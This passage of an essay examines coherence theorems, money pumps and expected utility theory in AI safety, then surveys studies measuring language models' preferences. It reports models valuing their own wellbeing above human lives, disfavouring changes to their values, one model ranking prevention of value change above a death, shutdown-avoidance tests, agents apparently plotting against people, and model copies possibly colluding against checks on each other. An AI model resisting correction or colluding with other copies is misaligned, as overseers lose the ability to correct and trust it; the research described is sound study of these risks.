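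Such an agent need not be badly designed either. Bales imagines one that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. A swindler might promise to prevent such suffering for £100, but the agent would first have to consider whether he was lying and whether it could put the money to better use.

### Whether any theorem supports the argument

Thornley, writing as EJT, made a broader objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For about fifteen years, people working on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must either act like an expected utility maximiser or risk choosing a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. Thornley looked up the theorems and found that none proves this.

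| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy certain axioms | Any mention of losing trades |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose exactly when its credences break the rules of probability or of conditionalisation | Any constraint on preferences |
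| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and losing trades |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | Agents whose preferences are incomplete or not transitive, since the theorem assumes they are neither |

Money-pump arguments fill part of this gap, but they rest on assumptions of their own. Thornley focused on completeness, the axiom his shutdown proposal drops.

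An agent with preferential gaps can avoid trades that leave it worse off than it started, as the ferry scheduler could, by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley proved that following this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A, the rule therefore forbids B, which is worse than A, and the only other option is C. The rule would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But C would then be worse than A too, and the agent would not have turned down A, because it would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse.

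John Wentworth had suggested a simple rule that works less well, under which an agent with preferential gaps swaps only for something it definitely prefers. This agent avoids the losing trades but can miss a gain. Suppose it owns a Fabergé egg and has a preferential gap between the egg and a lost wedding album. A trader offers it the album for the egg, and will then offer the egg plus a dollar for the album. The agent refuses the first swap, so it misses the chance to end up with both the egg and a dollar.

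The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended completeness by arguing that options an agent can no longer reach make no difference to what it is rational to choose now. If he is right, Thornley's rule is irrational, because it tells the agent to consider options it has given up. Thornley replied that the argument about AI needs a different premise, that advanced agents *will* ignore those options, and that an agent has good reason not to ignore them if remembering them saves it from loss. The reply is persuasive because the argument is a forecast about machines, and a proof about ideal rationality is evidence for the forecast only if something pushes machines towards the ideal. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may not be vulnerable to those either.

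Some readers thought Thornley had refuted a claim nobody made. One commenter pointed out that an extremely powerful AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one trivial situation that never arises. It would technically have no utility function but would be no safer. He challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that no theorem proves even the weaker claim he was targeting, which is that every agent without a utility function will choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The agents he later trained to accept shutdown are an early attempt to meet the commenter's challenge. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an AI behaves, whatever goes on inside it.

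### How much a capable agent would lose

An agent that is vulnerable to a money pump loses money only if somebody exploits it. Bales gives the example of a company board with three members. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, though each member's preferences are consistent. If each change of plan cost £10,000 in fees, a consultant could lead the board through three changes and back to its original plan for £30,000. Fierce competition hasn't made companies abandon majority voting, presumably because such consultants are rare or because voting has advantages that outweigh the danger.

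An exploiter can run a money pump only if they know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and own the things to trade. Anyone who meets these conditions could probably find an easier way to exploit the agent. Fraudsters use false information and states use military threats, and both methods work on victims whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

Making an agent immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making its preferences consistent could have gone into understanding the stock market. Exact maximisation takes too much computation when an agent distinguishes many states of the world. And an agent with circular preferences may not want a consistent successor. The fruit trader, for example, prefers bananas to apples. If it builds a machine that ranks apples first, carrots second and bananas third, the machine will pay to swap a banana for an apple, which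 the trader regards as paying to end up worse off.

Bales adds that greater intelligence might even make an agent easier to exploit. Psychologists have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, possibly because people make finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent.

The remaining claim is that pressure towards competence should tend to push trained agents closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, mostly in situations that come up often and where someone is likely to exploit a mistake. This conclusion is sensible, but we can't infer from it how close they will get.

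We would learn little even from a perfect fit. Even the fruit trader counts as a maximiser if we suppose it values a banana at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Doyle made the same point about AI programs in 1992. We can make predictions from a utility function only when we know something about its content. If a machine gains 1 unit of utility for every game of chess anyone wins, anywhere and at any time, we can predict that it will try to get more computers. We need evidence about a trained machine to know that it has a goal like that, and the theory can't supply that evidence.

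### Asking models what they prefer

The largest attempt to collect such evidence is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The researchers showed each model two descriptions at a time and required it to answer with the letter of the one it preferred. They repeated the questions with the order reversed and counted how often each option won.

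They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the counts. Because the models did not always give the same answer, each outcome x got an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.2 and 0.4 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 79 per cent of the time.

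The fit improved with model size. One test checked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of such sets, while the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their prizes, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the model had to estimate the chances itself, for example in questions about an election.

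Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance, but a designer who predicted such a model's choices from these utilities would still often be wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, valued one life in Japan at roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They made these comparisons by fitting a curve for each good, in which the utility of N units is a × ln(N) + b. If a is 1 for two goods and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one unit of the first is worth about ten of the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

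Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had changed, which resembles one of Bostrom's instrumental goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. Larger models also mostly disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

No trader had exploited these models, so their consistency can't have come from losing money. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences of different models grow more alike because the models are trained on similar text. This training may also explain some of the consistency, since most writers agree that saving a life is better than receiving ten dollars. The results therefore support the money-pump argument's prediction that agents will have consistent preferences, but not its explanation that they become consistent by losing money.

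*Utility Engineering* treats the findings as evidence that models have values of their own. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) suggests that the findings are unsurprising, because developers train models with methods that assume rational choice theory, and this may be why the models look like utility maximisers. If so, the theory influenced these agents indirectly, through the assumptions behind their training. Mazeika and colleagues had warned against confusing the reward used in training with a model's own preferences. Both points could be right, since a training method can shape an agent without giving it the goal its designers intended.

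### Changing the question

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express indifference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model may choose neither option. They also tested five leading models on questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

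Mazeika and colleagues partly controlled for order effects by asking every question with the options in both orders and averaging the answers. With this method, a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, as a model with no preference would. Averaging removes the bias from the utilities but hides how much of the behaviour came from it.

In the most detailed follow-up, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same forced choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The choices covered 50 outcomes in six areas, such as human lives, money and the model's own future, and the models could reason before they answered.

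The broad order hardly moved. The rankings from any two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model that put nuclear war near the bottom in one setting did so in the others. The details were much less stable:

| Measure | Result across the five models |
|---|---|
| Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between at least two settings | 60.8% |
| Largest exchange rate between two outcomes, divided by the smallest, for the median pair | 2.47 |
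| The same ratio when one outcome was money and the other a human life | about 1.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to its setting, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and none in the other three settings.

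To check that this wasn't noise, Trhlik and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which models compared countries on qualities such as culture and life expectancy. With Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting shifted the choices significantly in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing the randomness of the model's answers.

An agent like this could have consistent preferences within each task and still be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose an assistant that books travel values a ticket at £189 while writing one kind of document and at £100 while writing another, a difference about as large as the one for lives and money. It would buy the ticket for £180 during the first task and sell it for £110 during the second, losing £70. Nobody has shown that models make real purchases this way. A model writing a school essay may be guessing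 what the reader wants to see, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish such guesses from a change in the model's own preferences.

Two further results from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on what researchers measure. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices among actions with uncertain results, and found that these estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. This is Ramsey's method of measuring an agent's attitudes by its choices, and the finding gives some reason to distrust any study that relies on asking models what they prefer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with people on a scale of ten basic values, using about 150,000 questions to models. Advanced models clustered tightly around an idealised set of values, which the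 paper attributes to developers' efforts to make them stable and controllable tools. Models with similar general values may still make unstable trade-offs between them, just as people who all value both honesty and kindness may disagree about a white lie.

Consistency also matters when a model acts for somebody else. Designers now ask language models how much a user would pay for various things, fit a utility function to the answers and choose actions that maximise it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single utility function could reproduce such answers. If a model estimates that someone would pay £12 for a mug and £7 for a book, it should also estimate that she would pay £5 to exchange the book for the mug. The models' answers didn't fit this pattern, so a designer who fits a utility function to them gives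 her agent a specification that the answers don't support. The study tested judgements about a person's preferences, so it doesn't show how consistent a model's own preferences are.

Expected utility theory was useful for understanding these agents because it provided the tests that revealed both the regularities and the failures. Its usefulness is limited, however, because utilities fitted in one setting are a poor guide to fine distinctions in another. The distinctions that changed most between settings included those about human lives and the model's own survival, where a designer would most want a reliable answer.

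### Bad behaviour without a formal goal

The argument from harmful goals concerned an agent that faithfully implements a formal theory. A trained agent could behave harmfully even though nobody wrote a theory or a goal for it. GPT-4o's low regard for American lives is a small example, since its makers presumably did not intend it.

Training can also remove bad behaviour, at least where developers look for it. In January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic described the company's tests, in which one AI system puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent only by harming people, and another judges what the model does. He reported that fairly simple additions to training had almost eliminated one kind of misconduct in these tests.

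Within two weeks the writer Scott Alexander was discussing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, some of which appeared to be plotting against people. He couldn't tell whether they were only role-playing, and wondered whether they would stop if their plots ever became practical. Dai concluded from the two reports that the companies' methods do not work well in unfamiliar settings, even easily foreseeable ones.

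The posts on Moltbook are weak evidence of harmful goals, because an agent that writes about a plot has not carried one out, and language models were trained on many stories about villainous machines. They are better evidence that good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it, and the work of Trhlik and colleagues supports the same conclusion under more controlled conditions. This weakens the case for replacing theory with thorough testing, which Soares and Fallenstein had already criticised using the example of the circuit that became a radio. But it does not show that a theory of rationality would have helped designers predict the change in behaviour.

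### What researchers have concluded

Dai has since criticised the field's founding plans, including the plan to race to build friendly AI before anyone built unfriendly AI. He opposed that plan from the start, and he notes that Yudkowsky himself is now trying hard to change it. Dai also thinks that safety researchers inherited too much confidence in their ability to solve philosophical problems. He admits that he may have objected too weakly because he benefited from the field treating his own interest in decision theory as centrally important. He compares companies that try to build aligned AI with almost no professional philosophers to a firm building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

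One researcher who still works on the theory of agents strongly disagreed. They distinguished racing against other people from reaching a solution as fast as possible, and argued that even very successful regulation would only buy time, so the final solution has to be technical. They thought academic philosophers had failed because they lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides. The theory would have to cover beliefs, values and decisions together, since none of them makes much sense apart from its role in an agent. This is the original case for agent foundations, and the arrival of trained agents doesn't refute it. But as Shah had argued, it depends on having enough time, and capable agents have arrived before the theory.

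Dai also wondered whether decision theory had become prominent in AI safety by luck. He saw hardly any interest in it as a safety problem where Yudkowsky had little influence, such as in academic philosophy and at the large AI companies. Another safety researcher replied that people would have reached similar ideas anyway once they thought seriously about minds that run on computers. He added that the topic still comes up when he talks to safety staff at the leading companies.

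How models make decisions matters in practice because a company may use one copy of a model to check another's work. Like Schwarz's prisoner and her clone, the two copies reason alike, and they might cooperate against the company without exchanging a message. A copy that follows causal decision theory would treat the checker's decision as independent of its own. One that reasons evidentially could take its own willingness to cheat as a sign that the checker will let the cheating pass. A designer who relies on such checks therefore has reason to find out how her models choose, though she need not decide which theory of choice is correct. Dai considered this concern narrower than the original one, that a machine with a flawed decision theory might give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other machines.

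Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent, was recruiting for agent foundations research in 2026. Ngo, who had once compared rationality to fitness, wanted to join largely because its founders took seriously the possibility of discovering deep, principled theories of intelligence.

Resolution also plans to automate research on alignment. Ngo came to fear that this would mostly speed up AI in general, because a machine that can do alignment research is very similar to one that can do other AI research. Resolution had offered him a job and withdrawn the offer over his political statements, so he was not neutral, but he had already written to its founders about automated research during his interviews. Dai stopped working on decision theory in 2011 because of a similar concern, that somebody might one day find a use for an abstract theory. Ngo's concern is harder to dismiss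 because an automated researcher would be useful to a careless builder as soon as it worked.
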